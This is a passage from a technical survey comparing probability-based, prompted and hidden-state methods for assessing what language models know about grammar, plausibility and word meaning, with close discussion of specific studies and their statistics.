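The two archer sentences share their first four words, so the terms for those words cancel and the difference is again 6.91. Linguists call such sentences a minimal pair because they differ only in the respect under study.

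A metalinguistic prompt turns the same item into a question. In one version, the researcher asks "What word is most likely to come next in the following sentence", names the two options, and then repeats "The archer released the". The model might give *arrow* a probability of 0.90 and *interview* 0.05, a difference of 2.89 in natural log probability. It still favors *arrow*, but by a different margin than before, and on a harder item it might favor the other word.

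The researcher reads probabilities in both cases. The cases differ in whether the model is continuing a text or judging one, so the expected rating of 6.155 for *coast* and *shore* is still a prompted measure, even though the researcher calculated it from probabilities rather than taking a printed answer.

### The study that started the debate

Hu and Levy compared the two methods on three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 (80 million to 3 billion parameters) and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. They used four tasks, each less similar to next-word prediction than the one before.

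| Task | Direct measurement | Prompted question | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Probability of the true last word | What word comes next? | 606 texts |
| Word comparison | Probabilities of two last words | Which of these words is likelier? | 395 pairs |
| Sentence judgment | Probabilities of two sentences | Is this a good sentence? (asked of each) | 735 pairs |
| Sentence comparison | Probabilities of two sentences | Which sentence is better? | The same 735 pairs |

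Each task had three prompts. The simplest put the sentence right next to where the model had to answer. Another added an instruction that began by calling the model a helpful writing assistant. The most complex put the sentence first and the question after it.

Direct measurement almost always did as well as prompting or better. The few exceptions included the two GPT-3.5 models, which did relatively well on word comparison with the most complex prompt. The item-by-item correlation between the two methods' margins weakened as the task became less like word prediction and as the prompt became less like a plain sentence. Models that could do the prompted grammar task at all did it better when they saw both sentences together.

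The word prediction result is the least surprising, since the direct method there is the task the model trained on. Word comparison is more relevant to ratings of meaning, because choosing *arrow* over *interview* requires some knowledge of what archers do.

The study has two limits that matter for chat models. Its prompts included no worked examples, and it left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't supply token probabilities for them. Direct measurement needs more access than an expected rating, which requires only the probabilities of the model's own reply. For direct measurement, the model must score text that the researcher supplies. OpenAI stopped offering this scoring for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before the paper was accepted.

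### A rating from 1 to 7

None of those prompts asked for a number on a scale, but Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) asked for one in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*. They tested whether three models with 7 billion parameters (Mistral, Falcon and MPT), each in a base and a tuned version, could tell plausible events from implausible ones. The hardest items reversed the roles of two people, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The second event is unusual but possible, and both sentences contain the same words, so a model can't succeed just by noticing an odd word.

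The rating prompt used a plausibility scale from 1 ("completely implausible") to 7 ("completely plausible"), with instructions much like those for the human raters. A forced-choice prompt included both sentences, and the model had to pick the more plausible one. The table gives Mistral's accuracy on the role-reversed sentences.

| Method | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence probabilities | 0.82 | 0.73 |
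| Rating from 1 to 7 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Forced choice | 0.63 | 0.84 |

For the tuned model, the rating prompt was the least accurate and the forced choice the most accurate. Even the forced choice fell well short of people's average ratings, which were higher for the plausible sentence in 95% of pairs. Falcon and MPT performed at chance on every prompt, although their word probabilities were 71% to 79% accurate on the same sentences. A researcher who used only the prompts would have concluded that these two models had no information about who tutors whom.

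The low score for ratings may be partly due to how ties were scored. A pair counted as correct only if the plausible sentence got the higher rating, so ties counted as failures. A model choosing at random among seven ratings would tie on one pair in seven and succeed on only 43% of pairs, instead of 50%. If the tuned Mistral tied on a fifth of the pairs, breaking those ties at random would raise its accuracy from 0.61 to 0.71, close to the 0.73 from probabilities. Using the model's expected ratings would have made the comparison fairer because they rarely tie, like human averages, which have decimals.

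Scoring can't explain the rest of the results, though. Forced choice allows no ties, and Falcon and MPT failed at that too. The tuned Mistral also did better on forced choice than when judged by its word probabilities, which doesn't fit the idea that a model's answers always understate what it has learned.

### Added task demands

Developmental psychologists have long faced a similar problem. A child who has the ability a test is meant to measure may still fail because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. Psychologists call these extra challenges task demands. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) distinguishes them from difficulty. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, while turning the sums into word problems adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic.

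Hu and Frank predicted that added demands would hurt weaker models most. They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Two of their tests compared a metalinguistic prompt with direct measurement. One involved predicting the last word of a passage, and the other used grammatical pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". Direct measurement generally gave better results, and the gap was smaller for larger models. This trend was statistically significant for both tasks, but only narrowly for grammar (p = 0.046), where the Pythia and OLMo families showed almost no trend.

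They also followed OLMo 7B through its training. Its directly measured word predictions levelled off early, while its answers to the prompt's question about the word kept improving for longer.

Besides making the judgment itself, a model giving a rating from 1 to 7 has to interpret *similar in meaning*, keep track of which end of the scale is which, and convert its comparison into one of seven digits. A forced choice has no scale, which may be why Mistral did better with it. But Hu and Frank tested only base models, and chat tuning trains a model on this kind of request. Their result therefore gives much more reason to distrust a low rating from a small or untuned model than one from a large chat model.

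### The near-twin test

The task-demands account assumes that a prompted answer draws on the same knowledge as the probabilities but reflects it less accurately. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested that assumption on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used 1,048 minimal pairs from BLiMP, a standard grammar benchmark, and from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. For each pair, they calculated a direct preference from the two sentence probabilities and a prompted preference from the answers to eight prompts.

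Both methods were accurate, but they didn't agree much. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa was about 0.25. If each method picked the grammatical sentence in 90% of pairs, the two would agree by chance on (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 82% of pairs. A kappa of 0.25 would then mean that they agreed on 86.5% and shared only about a third of their errors. If the prompted answers were the probabilities with a little noise added, the two methods should get the same pairs wrong far more often.

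Even when agreement is low, a model's answers may still depend slightly on its own probabilities. One test is whether the answers match the model's own probabilities better than they match another model's. If the two models differ in training data or design, however, a better match is weak evidence. Song and colleagues therefore included versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random seed used in training, so their probabilities were very similar but not identical. Suppose one version gives "Every child have studied" an unusually high probability. If its answers depend on its probabilities, they should also favor that sentence, while the other version's answers should not.

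The researchers ran this test on the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model, and the correlation with an unrelated model's probabilities was only 0.03 lower. No correlation exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A second experiment tested next-word choices in ordinary text, nonsense sentences and random strings of words, and it also found no advantage for a model's own probabilities.

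Song and colleagues conclude that prompted knowledge of language is real but distinct from the knowledge a model uses to assign probabilities. They acknowledge that this is a null result and that another setting might give a different one. Some studies that first trained models to predict their own behaviour did report signs of self-access. The null result also calls for caution because the prompted answers correlate so weakly with any model's probabilities that a small advantage for the model's own would be hard to detect. In addition, the near-twins had only 7 or 13 billion parameters. The researchers repeated the analysis with large models alone and again found no sign of self-access, but none of those models had a twin that differed only in its seed.

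### When asking does better

The same study found that models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when the researchers compared probabilities, while models with 70 billion or more were more accurate when the researchers asked them directly.

This limits the claim that prompting understates what a model knows. For a small model, the prompted score is normally lower than the direct one, and a researcher can reasonably treat it as an underestimate. For a large model, the prompted score is often higher, so a researcher can't assume that it is an underestimate. A higher prompted score must also draw on something that the sentence probabilities don't capture. This could be the same knowledge, measured without the influence of word frequency and similar factors, or it could be explicit knowledge of grammar of the kind found in textbooks. Linguistics articles conventionally mark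 ungrammatical examples with an asterisk, so a model's training data may even have included the judgments for some of the *Linguistic Inquiry* sentences.

If the extra accuracy comes from explicit knowledge, prompting can overstate how well the model has learned the patterns it uses when it writes. Likewise, if a large model used stored facts about synonyms to rate *coast* and *shore*, the rating could be more accurate than the representation it is supposed to measure.

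#### Results from 2026

Newer models mostly continue the trend. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilt the BLiMP benchmark with common, rare and very rare words, and compared sentence probabilities with models' answers when prompted to judge whether each sentence was grammatically acceptable. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the three largest models got right.

| Model | Base, probabilities | Base, yes/no prompt | Tuned, probabilities | Tuned, yes/no prompt |
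|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.4 | 81.1 | 58.9 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.3 | 82.7 | 76.4 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.6 | 85.9 | 75.2 | 87.2 |

Asking the models gave better results than measuring their probabilities directly in every row, even for the base models. Size still mattered, since a small Gemma base model scored 77.3% from its probabilities but only 52.9%, close to chance, when asked.

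Judged by its word probabilities, the tuned Gemma was much less accurate on grammar than its base model, yet it gave the best answers of all. It seems unlikely that tuning both destroyed grammatical knowledge and improved the answers. White and Arase suggest that after tuning, the probability of a bare sentence partly reflects the patterns of dialogue. Tuning raised Llama's accuracy slightly and lowered Qwen's by only 1.4 points, so the loss may be limited to certain models, although White and Arase describe it as consistent.

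In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested emphasis rather than grammar. Emphasis can change what a sentence means or whether it answers a question. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" answers the question of who Phil gave a book to, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd reply. Pasternak tested seventeen tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on 282 such pairs. Probabilities beat chance for every model and beat prompting for the small ones. For the larger Gemma 4 models, forced-choice prompts were much more accurate than probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3% with one of the prompts. Yes/no questions about single sentences did much worse than forced choices, unlike in White and Arase's grammar test.

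Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely produce unprompted capitals or bold type, so both sentences in a pair have low probabilities for reasons unrelated to meaning. In a forced choice, the emphasis is already in the text the model reads, so the model's likelihood of writing it no longer matters. To test this, Pasternak replaced the capitals and bold type with random strings of symbols, which models are even less likely to write. Accuracy fell for both methods, but it fell more for probabilities. The number of cases in which a forced choice significantly beat probabilities rose from five to twelve.

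Results on implied meaning are less clear. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied Hu and Levy's design to inferences such as the one from "The movie is good" to "The movie is not excellent". The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, yet prompting mostly beat direct measurement, and the two methods correlated at only about 0.10 to 0.25. But the probability comparison was unfair, because the sentence that counted as correct always contained an extra word, *not*, and every extra word lowers a sentence's probability. This alone could explain much of the poor direct score, regardless of how well the models handled the inference.

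Some researchers still prefer probabilities on principle. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026), for example, cites Hu and Levy as its reason for not using prompted judgments. That choice is sound for small models, but for large tuned ones it now needs a separate justification. None of the 2026 comparisons included numeric ratings, so it is still unclear whether ratings from 1 to 7 have improved with model size as much as forced choices have.

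### Competence and performance

These results relate to an older dispute about whether failing at a task shows a lack of knowledge. In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence (a speaker's knowledge of a language) from performance (how the speaker uses it on a given occasion). For example, a tired person can lose track of a long sentence without having forgotten any grammar.

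The linguist Roni Katzir argues that this excuse doesn't apply to language models. As Hu and Levy report the argument, a model's weights and the preceding text fully determine its next-word probabilities, and the model always computes them in full, so fatigue or lack of time can't explain its errors. When models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". On this view, if a chat model gives *coast* and *shore* a 2, it has no better judgment of the pair that the rating failed to express.

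The psychologist Chaz Firestone and the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen argue instead that a comparison between people and machines is fair only if the researcher controls the test conditions for both. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Firestone's point is that differences in how people and machines take a test may keep a score from reflecting competence. A human participant in a rating study has usually been given instructions and has used rating scales before, while a base model that sees only the question has had neither advantage.

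In their reply to Katzir, Hu and Levy apply the distinction between competence and performance to the model itself. They suggest that the probabilities a model assigns to sentences correspond to its competence, and its answers to prompts to its performance. A model can fail to use information in its answer even though that information shapes its probabilities. They add that models often correct their errors when the prompt contains examples or when they can write out their reasoning first. The improvement from written reasoning is a good answer to the claim that more time doesn't help a model, because writing out its reasoning gives it more computation before it answers.

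Two years later, the near-twin test exposed a weakness in the reply. In people, performance draws on competence, however imperfectly. If a model's answers don't draw on its own probabilities in particular, it is misleading to call the answers performance and the probabilities competence. Pasternak suggests instead that sentence probabilities test what a model would produce, that prompts test how it interprets what it reads, and that neither is the one true measure of what it knows. This explains why each method works better in different circumstances, but it doesn't settle whether the prompted judgment uses the same information about meaning that the model uses when it reads for any other purpose.

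#### The exchange in PNAS

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked two GPT-3 models and ChatGPT whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct, ten times each. Only 57.2% of their 2,400 answers were right. The models said "yes" 74.7% of the time, and none of them beat chance on ungrammatical sentences. They also changed their answers between repetitions. Dentella and colleagues argued that a system that had learned the rules would apply them reliably, especially since it never gets tired or distracted.

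The changing answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the models ran at their default settings and some of the variation probably comes from random sampling. But sampling doesn't explain the low accuracy, since the bias towards "yes" remained when the researchers kept only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) that the question tested whether models knew what "grammatically correct" means as well as whether they knew grammar. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant feature and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. The models' accuracy was at or near the maximum for every construction except sentences with several nested clauses, on which people scored only 47.1%. The differences in probability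 also predicted which sentences people would accept, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 between acceptance and surprisal, a measure of how improbable a sentence is under the model.

They then pointed out that in the original test, people had pressed one of two keys, while the models had answered freely. When given the exact instructions people had seen, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 matched the official answers better than people did. The two GPT-3 models stayed near chance.

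Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) object in *Reply to Hu et al* that comparing probabilities replaces an absolute judgment about one sentence with a relative judgment about two. The objection is fair, and it matters here because a rating from 1 to 7 is supposed to be absolute. A model could give "The nanny tutored the boy" a slightly higher probability than its reverse and still rate both at 7, passing the relative test but failing the absolute one. But the objection doesn't apply to the GPT-4 result, which came from absolute judgments made on the same terms as people's.

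Both sides can also be right about the older models. Their probabilities favoured grammatical sentences, but the models couldn't reliably identify those sentences when asked. Whether that counts as knowing grammar depends on which ability one means. The "official answers" also call for some caution, since 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study had marked as ungrammatical. Hu and colleagues attribute this to real variation among speakers.

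### Probabilities are outputs too

A word's probability comes from the same final step that produces a rating, so measuring it does not directly show the model's internal representations. It measures how likely the word is to come next in text, and meaning is only one of the things that affect that likelihood.

Length is the simplest of the other factors. If every word in a sentence has a probability of 0.2, five words give 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 and six give 0.000064, so the longer sentence is one-fifth as probable, however sensible it is. Word frequency and the way the tokenizer splits words also affect the probability. Kauf and colleagues also mention reporting bias. People tend to write about what is new or unusual and leave out what everybody knows, so text is a distorted record of what is plausible.

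Minimal pairs remove some of these influences. In *FreqBLiMP*, replacing common words with very rare ones made both sentences in a pair much less probable, but reduced the base models' accuracy at picking the grammatical sentence by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. Minimal pairs work less well when the sentences differ in a content word, as the archer sentences do. Suppose a researcher compares *longbow* and *guitar* after "The archer strung the", then repeats the comparison after a neutral beginning. The probabilities in this example are invented.

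| Beginning | *longbow* | *guitar* |
|---|---|---|
| "The archer strung the" | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| "The person strung the" | 0.0001 | 0.10 |

The plain comparison favours *guitar* because guitars come up more often in text. But mentioning an archer made *longbow* a hundred times more probable and *guitar* a fifth as probable. The model clearly has information connecting archers with longbows, yet the usual direct measurement would have scored this item as a failure. Direct measurement, like prompting, can understate what a model represents.

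The researcher also has to decide which words to count. In another experiment, Kauf and colleagues followed either "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween" or an unrelated sentence with "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail". For all six models, the probability of the key word, here *beak*, was higher after the related sentence in at least 90% of items. When they used the probability of the whole sentence, the figure dropped to between 76% and 84%. Once a model has read *beak*, the yellow tail becomes more predictable, even after the unrelated sentence. The same model can therefore look more or less sensitive to context on the same items, depending on which words the researcher counts.

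*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) shows more directly that hidden states can contain information that a comparison of probabilities misses. A probe that read grammaticality from hidden states outperformed sentence probabilities on grammar benchmarks, and its scores correlated only weakly with those probabilities. Probabilities did better than the probe at distinguishing plausible from implausible sentences, which is unsurprising because the probe had learned to detect grammaticality.

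### A check for *coast* and *shore*

Word probabilities offer an obvious direct measure of plausibility and grammar, because a bad sentence should be less probable than a good one. Similarity has no such measure, because no word's probability at any position in a text measures how similar *coast* is to *shore*. Hu and Levy acknowledge that some questions are hard to translate into probabilities.

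The researcher could get closer by measuring how interchangeable the two words are. This would involve collecting many sentences that contain *coast*, replacing it with *shore*, and recording how much the probabilities of the following words change. In "They sailed along the coast until", replacing *coast* with *shore* should change those probabilities little, while replacing it with *lawyer* should change them a great deal. Averaging the change over the sentences gives one number for each pair of words, and the researcher can then compare the order of the pairs with their order in the ratings. The words should ideally have similar frequencies and include some opposites, such as *hot* and *cold*, which could look similar on this measure and still deserve a low rating.

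If the two orders agreed, the ratings would reflect more than skill at answering questions about words, because the same pattern would appear without a question. A model could still have arrived at each pattern separately, as the near-twin results suggest for grammar. If the orders disagreed, the researcher would have to find out whether the rating, the probabilities or the choice of sentences caused the disagreement. The researcher would suspect the rating first in a small model and the probabilities first in a large chat model, particularly one like the tuned Gemma 4.

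## Checking the ratings against the model's hidden states

Ratings and word probabilities both come from the model's final step. If a model's weights are public, researchers can also record the hidden states that lead up to that step and compare them with the ratings. On the representational reading of the 6 for *coast* and *shore*, word pairs with more similar hidden-state vectors should get higher ratings.

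The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Place each word in a piece of text and run the model on it.
2. Record the hidden state at the word's position, in one layer or in all of them.
3. Average the vectors of a large vocabulary and subtract that average from each word's vector.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of words, or train a probe.
5. Correlate the results with the ratings of the same pairs.

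Researchers carry out these steps in different ways, and the differences can decide the result.

### Which layer, token and context

The final layer is usually a poor place to look for word meaning. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) used hidden states from ten models to predict 58 properties of words, including frequency, valence and concreteness. The final layer was not the best for any property in any model. In the five models that process text from left to right, as chat models do, the best layer was in the last fifth of the network less than 1% of the time. Word frequency was easiest to predict from early layers, and valence and concreteness from later ones.

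A likely reason is that the last layers prepare the next token. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) used layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers on that assumption, without testing it. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes a different problem with the earliest layers. The text has passed through too few attention steps for the model to gather the context, so the vector for *bank* may hardly depend on whether the preceding words mention a river or a loan. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites work on Llama-2 in which information about word senses peaked around layers 6 to 8 of 32.

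But there are exceptions. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) tested the Pythia family of base models on ambiguous nouns. In the 410-million-parameter version, the last of the 24 layers matched human judgments best. A researcher can try every layer, but the best of 32 correlations will be too high if the researcher uses the same pairs to choose the layer and calculate the reported correlation. It is safer to choose the layer using some pairs and report the correlation for the others.

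The next choice is which token's vector to use when a word is split into several. Llama 3.1 splits *corkscrew* into "c", "orks" and "crew". *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* used only the vector at "crew", which already includes information from the two earlier pieces through attention. Schiekiera and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the pieces instead.

The researcher could also take the vector from the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. That vector contains whatever the model has computed about its answer, so it would be expected to predict the rating. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledged this problem with their probe of self-reports. Vectors from the positions of *coast* and *shore* provide a harder test.

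The context given with a word also affects how good the predictions are. Tikhomirova and Wulff compared three methods: the word alone, the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and an average over 50 web sentences containing the word. The average over sentences gave the best predictions, followed by the question and then the word alone. The choice of method made about as much difference as the choice of model.

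Schiekiera and colleagues got the opposite ranking when they compared hidden states with the models' own choices between words. The correlation was 0.35 with vectors averaged over 50 sentences, 0.43 with the question about meaning, and 0.46 with the instructions for the choice task. The best match also moved from about 72% of the way through the network to about 30%. They suggest that averaging over many sentences mixes senses and topics. Both results could be right, because one study predicted human norms and the other predicted a model's behaviour. The rating prompt is the most natural context for checking a rating, since the model was processing that text when it gave the number.

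### Why a narrow cone distorts cosine similarity

Hidden states tend to lie within a narrow cone, a pattern called anisotropy. In an earlier example, adding the same large vector to *coast* and *lawyer* raised their cosine from 0 to 0.95. If every cosine rose but the pairs kept their order, the rank correlation with the ratings would not change. But a shared vector can also change the order of the pairs, as in this invented example.

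| Pair | Vectors | Cosine | Cosine after adding (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *coast*, *shore* | (8, 0) and (3, 0) | 1 | 0.927 |
| *spoon*, *lawyer* | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.980 |

*Spoon* and *lawyer* pointed in opposite directions, yet they now look more alike than *coast* and *shore*. Once the shared vector is long, every arrow points roughly along it, and the angle between two arrows depends mainly on how far apart their tips are sideways. For a shared vector of length L and a much smaller sideways distance d,

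cosine ≈ 1 − d² / (2L²)

The tips of the vectors for *spoon* and *lawyer* are only 2 apart, which gives 1 − 4/200 = 0.98, while the tips for *coast* and *shore* are 5 apart. So words with short vectors look similar, whichever way the vectors originally pointed.

Subtracting (0, 10) would restore the original cosines. In practice, researchers don't know the shared vector and have to estimate it by averaging the vectors of many words. The four words here are too few, because their average is (2.75, 10), and subtracting it would leave *spoon* and *lawyer* pointing in the same direction. Schiekiera and colleagues averaged over thousands of nouns.

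The crowding varies widely between models. In *Lost in Disambiguation*, Capone, Auriemma and colleagues (2024) drew 1,000 random pairs of tokens from each of three chat models' answers and calculated their cosines in the last layer. The average was 0.14 for a Mistral model, 0.23 for a Llama model and 0.75 for a Gemma model. Two words with a cosine of 0.75 could therefore be unusually close in the Mistral model but no closer than an average random pair in the Gemma model.

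### Cosine similarity or a probe

Even after the subtraction, the cosine depends on every number in a vector, relevant or not. Suppose the third number in these invented vectors shows whether *lamb* means an animal or meat, and the first two reflect the topic of the sentence.

| Two uses of *lamb* | Vectors | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Different senses, same topic | (10, 10, 1) and (10, 10, −1) | 0.990 |
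| Same sense, different topics | (10, 4, 1) and (4, 10, 1) | 0.692 |

The cosine ranks the pairs the wrong way round, although anyone who looked only at the third number could tell the senses apart every time. A probe can learn to do that. A linear probe predicts a rating by giving each number in the hidden state a weight:

predicted rating = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

It learns b and the weights from words that people have already rated, and the researcher then tests it on other words.

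This flexibility is also the main danger, because a linear probe with more weights than training words can fit any set of ratings perfectly, including random ones. The largest hidden states that Tikhomirova and Wulff studied contain 5,376 numbers, each with its own weight, and each probe learned from about 3,200 words. They therefore used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and scored the probes only on words left out of training.

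They also ran a control task, in which the same probe tries to learn something that the hidden states can't contain. They shuffled the human ratings among the words, trained the probe again, and subtracted its score from the real one:

selectivity = R² with the true ratings − R² with shuffled ratings

The R² scores on shuffled ratings ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. (An R² below 0 means that the predictions were worse than giving every word the average rating.) A probe that scores 0.50 on the true ratings and −0.10 on shuffled ones has a selectivity of 0.60, so a layer's selectivity is higher when the shuffled probe does worse. The subtraction changed the results for the models that read in both directions, where the last fifth of the layers contained 7% of the best layers by selectivity but 30% by ordinary R². For the left-to-right models, the last fifth contained less than 1% by either measure.

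Shuffling shows that the probe isn't just fitting noise, but it doesn't show which property the probe has found. If common words tend to be more pleasant, a probe could predict valence partly from frequency, and shuffling would remove that link along with the one the researcher is testing for. To rule this out, the researcher would have to predict valence from frequency first and then see how much the hidden states improve the prediction.

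### Ratings that didn't match the vectors

Capone and colleagues made the most direct comparison between ratings and hidden states. They used 236 pairs of sentences that share a word, for example one with several senses. Three chat models rated how similar the two uses of the word were, from 1 to 100. The researchers also calculated the cosine similarity between the word's vectors in the two sentences. The table gives rank correlations, using vectors from the last layer.

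| Model | Ratings and people | Vectors and people | Ratings and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.404 | −0.020 | 0.042 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.446 | 0.001 | 0.056 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.616 | 0.110 | 0.118 |

The models' ratings agreed moderately with human ratings but hardly at all with the models' own vectors. Even with vectors averaged over the last four layers, the highest correlation between ratings and vectors was still only 0.066. With 236 pairs, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.13, so none of the figures in the last column is distinguishable from zero. The sample is also too small to rule out a weak link, and for Llama the data are compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.24.

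Eighteen of the pairs had no human ratings, so Capone and colleagues assigned scores themselves, near 0.01 for the 11 pairs with unrelated senses and near 1 for the seven with the same sense in similar contexts. Without these easy cases, the correlation between Llama's ratings and people's falls from 0.616 to 0.583. The highest correlation between ratings and vectors becomes 0.18, for Gemma. That figure may be a misprint for 0.018, because a correlation of 0.18 over 218 pairs would be statistically significant and the paper does not mark it as significant.

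Noise in Llama's ratings could explain only part of their weak correlation with the vectors. The models' decoding involved random sampling, so another run could have given different ratings. But Llama's ratings correlated with people's at 0.616, so by the formula for the highest expected correlation, their reliability must be at least about 0.616², or 0.38. Even at that reliability, removing all the noise would raise Llama's correlation with the vectors only from 0.118 to about 0.19.

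The order in which each model answered is a more serious concern. The model first rewrote the two sentences, then gave its reasons, and then gave the rating. Capone and colleagues took the vectors from the rewritten sentences, so they compared a word's vector with a rating that the model chose several sentences later, with its written reasons to draw on. They had a good reason for this order, because when they asked for the rating first in preliminary tests, the models tended to give every pair the same number.

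### Choices that did match

Schiekiera and colleagues found a much stronger link using choices between words instead of ratings. They ran more than 17.5 million trials across eight chat-tuned models, using 5,000 common nouns.

For each noun in the forced-choice task, the model picked two words from each of 313 short lists that together covered all the other nouns. In the free-association task, the model named five words it associated with the noun, and the researchers repeated this 126 times per noun. Each noun therefore had a row of counts showing how often the model had linked each word to it. The researchers reduced the influence of words that the model gave for almost every noun, then treated two nouns as similar if their rows were similar.

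They then correlated these similarities with the cosines between the nouns' hidden states. The figures below are averages over all models, layers and contexts.

| Source of the similarities | Correlation with a model's hidden-state similarities |
|---|---|
| Other models' hidden states | 0.74 |
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, a set of fixed word vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
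| BERT, an older language model | 0.11 |

Forced choice probably did better than free association because it tests every pair of nouns. When a model can answer with any word, two related nouns may share few answers, which makes their similarity hard to estimate. A rating task can also test every pair, but it wouldn't necessarily reach 0.43, since a rating question includes no alternatives to compare. Rating every pair once would also take about 12.5 million questions per model, compared with 1.6 million forced-choice trials.

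The match was also better for broad relations than for close ones. On average, a noun's five nearest neighbors in the hidden states and its five nearest according to the forced choices had only one noun in common. The method could therefore show that *coast* is closer to *shore* than to *lawyer*, but might not show whether *shore* or *beach* is closer.

#### How much belongs to the model itself

The 0.74 in the first row changes the meaning of the 0.43. Models trained on similar text arrive at similar hidden-state geometry, so a model's choices could match its own hidden states just because they match every model's. Schiekiera and colleagues tested for this with a regression:

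hidden-state similarity = a + b₁ (FastText) + b₂ (BERT) + b₃ (other models) + b₄ (forced choice) + b₅ (free association)

Each bracket stands for the similarity of the same two nouns according to that source. The researchers fitted the regression on pairs drawn from 80% of the nouns and tested it on all 499,500 pairs among the remaining 20%. No noun appeared in both sets, so the regression couldn't succeed by learning about particular nouns.

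The regression had an R² of 0.569 without the model's behaviour and 0.587 with both kinds of behaviour. The researchers reported an average gain of 0.022 from forced choice alone, slightly more than the difference between those totals, and 0.002 from free association. Forced choice therefore explained about a twentieth of the variation that the other predictors had not. When the researchers did not subtract the average vector, the gain shrank to 0.004 but was still positive for all eight models.

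If models share most of their geometry, we would expect a small gain, because a model's own behaviour can add little. Still, the small gain means that most of what the forced choices reveal about one model's hidden states could have come from other models. Similarly, Song and colleagues found that a model's answers about grammar matched a very similar model's probabilities as well as its own.

The choices were distinctive to each model. A classifier given one noun's similarities to 1,000 others identified which of the eight models had produced them 99.96% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. With free associations, its accuracy was 58.7%. Since such distinctive choices improved the predictions so little, some of the differences between models' choices may come from habits of choosing, or from information in the hidden states that the cosine doesn't capture. Schiekiera and colleagues note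 that their results are correlational, so a match doesn't show that the hidden-state similarities caused the choices.

### Hidden states that match people better than the ratings do

Two other studies compared hidden states with human ratings. Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, asked four models to rate how concrete a noun was from 1 to 5, either on its own or in a sentence from Wikipedia. They recorded the models' ratings and also trained a probe to predict the human rating from the hidden state at the last token of the same prompt. The table shows how closely the models' ratings and the probe's predictions matched the human ratings.

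| Model | Number, noun alone | Probe, noun alone | Number, noun in a sentence | Probe, noun in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Agreement was higher for nouns alone, as expected, because the people had rated the nouns without a sentence. The gap between the models' ratings and the probes suggests that the models had information about concreteness that their answers didn't express. The ratings would then understate what the models represent, but several features of the comparison favour the probe.

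The probe was trained on thousands of human ratings, while the model was given only a one-sentence question that neither defined concreteness nor labelled the bottom of the scale. The probe could also give any decimal, but if the model answers in whole numbers, it has only five options. Averaging those options, weighted by the probability the model gives each, might have closed part of the gap. Ghosh and Jiang also chose the prompt wording that gave the probe its highest correlation, which fell to about 0.80 when the noun came earlier in the prompt.

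The 0.98 correlation looks too high, because a probe would normally need human averages with a reliability of at least 0.96 to reach it. Repeated nouns may have raised it. The 25,000 sentences contained only 15,853 different nouns, so more than a third of the items repeated an earlier noun, and removing the sentence makes such items identical. Ghosh and Jiang don't report keeping all copies of a noun together in either the training or the test data. If copies were split between the two, the probe could have memorised many of the test nouns during training. Their probe was also a network with three hidden layers and more than two million weights, which makes memorising easier than it would be for a linear probe.

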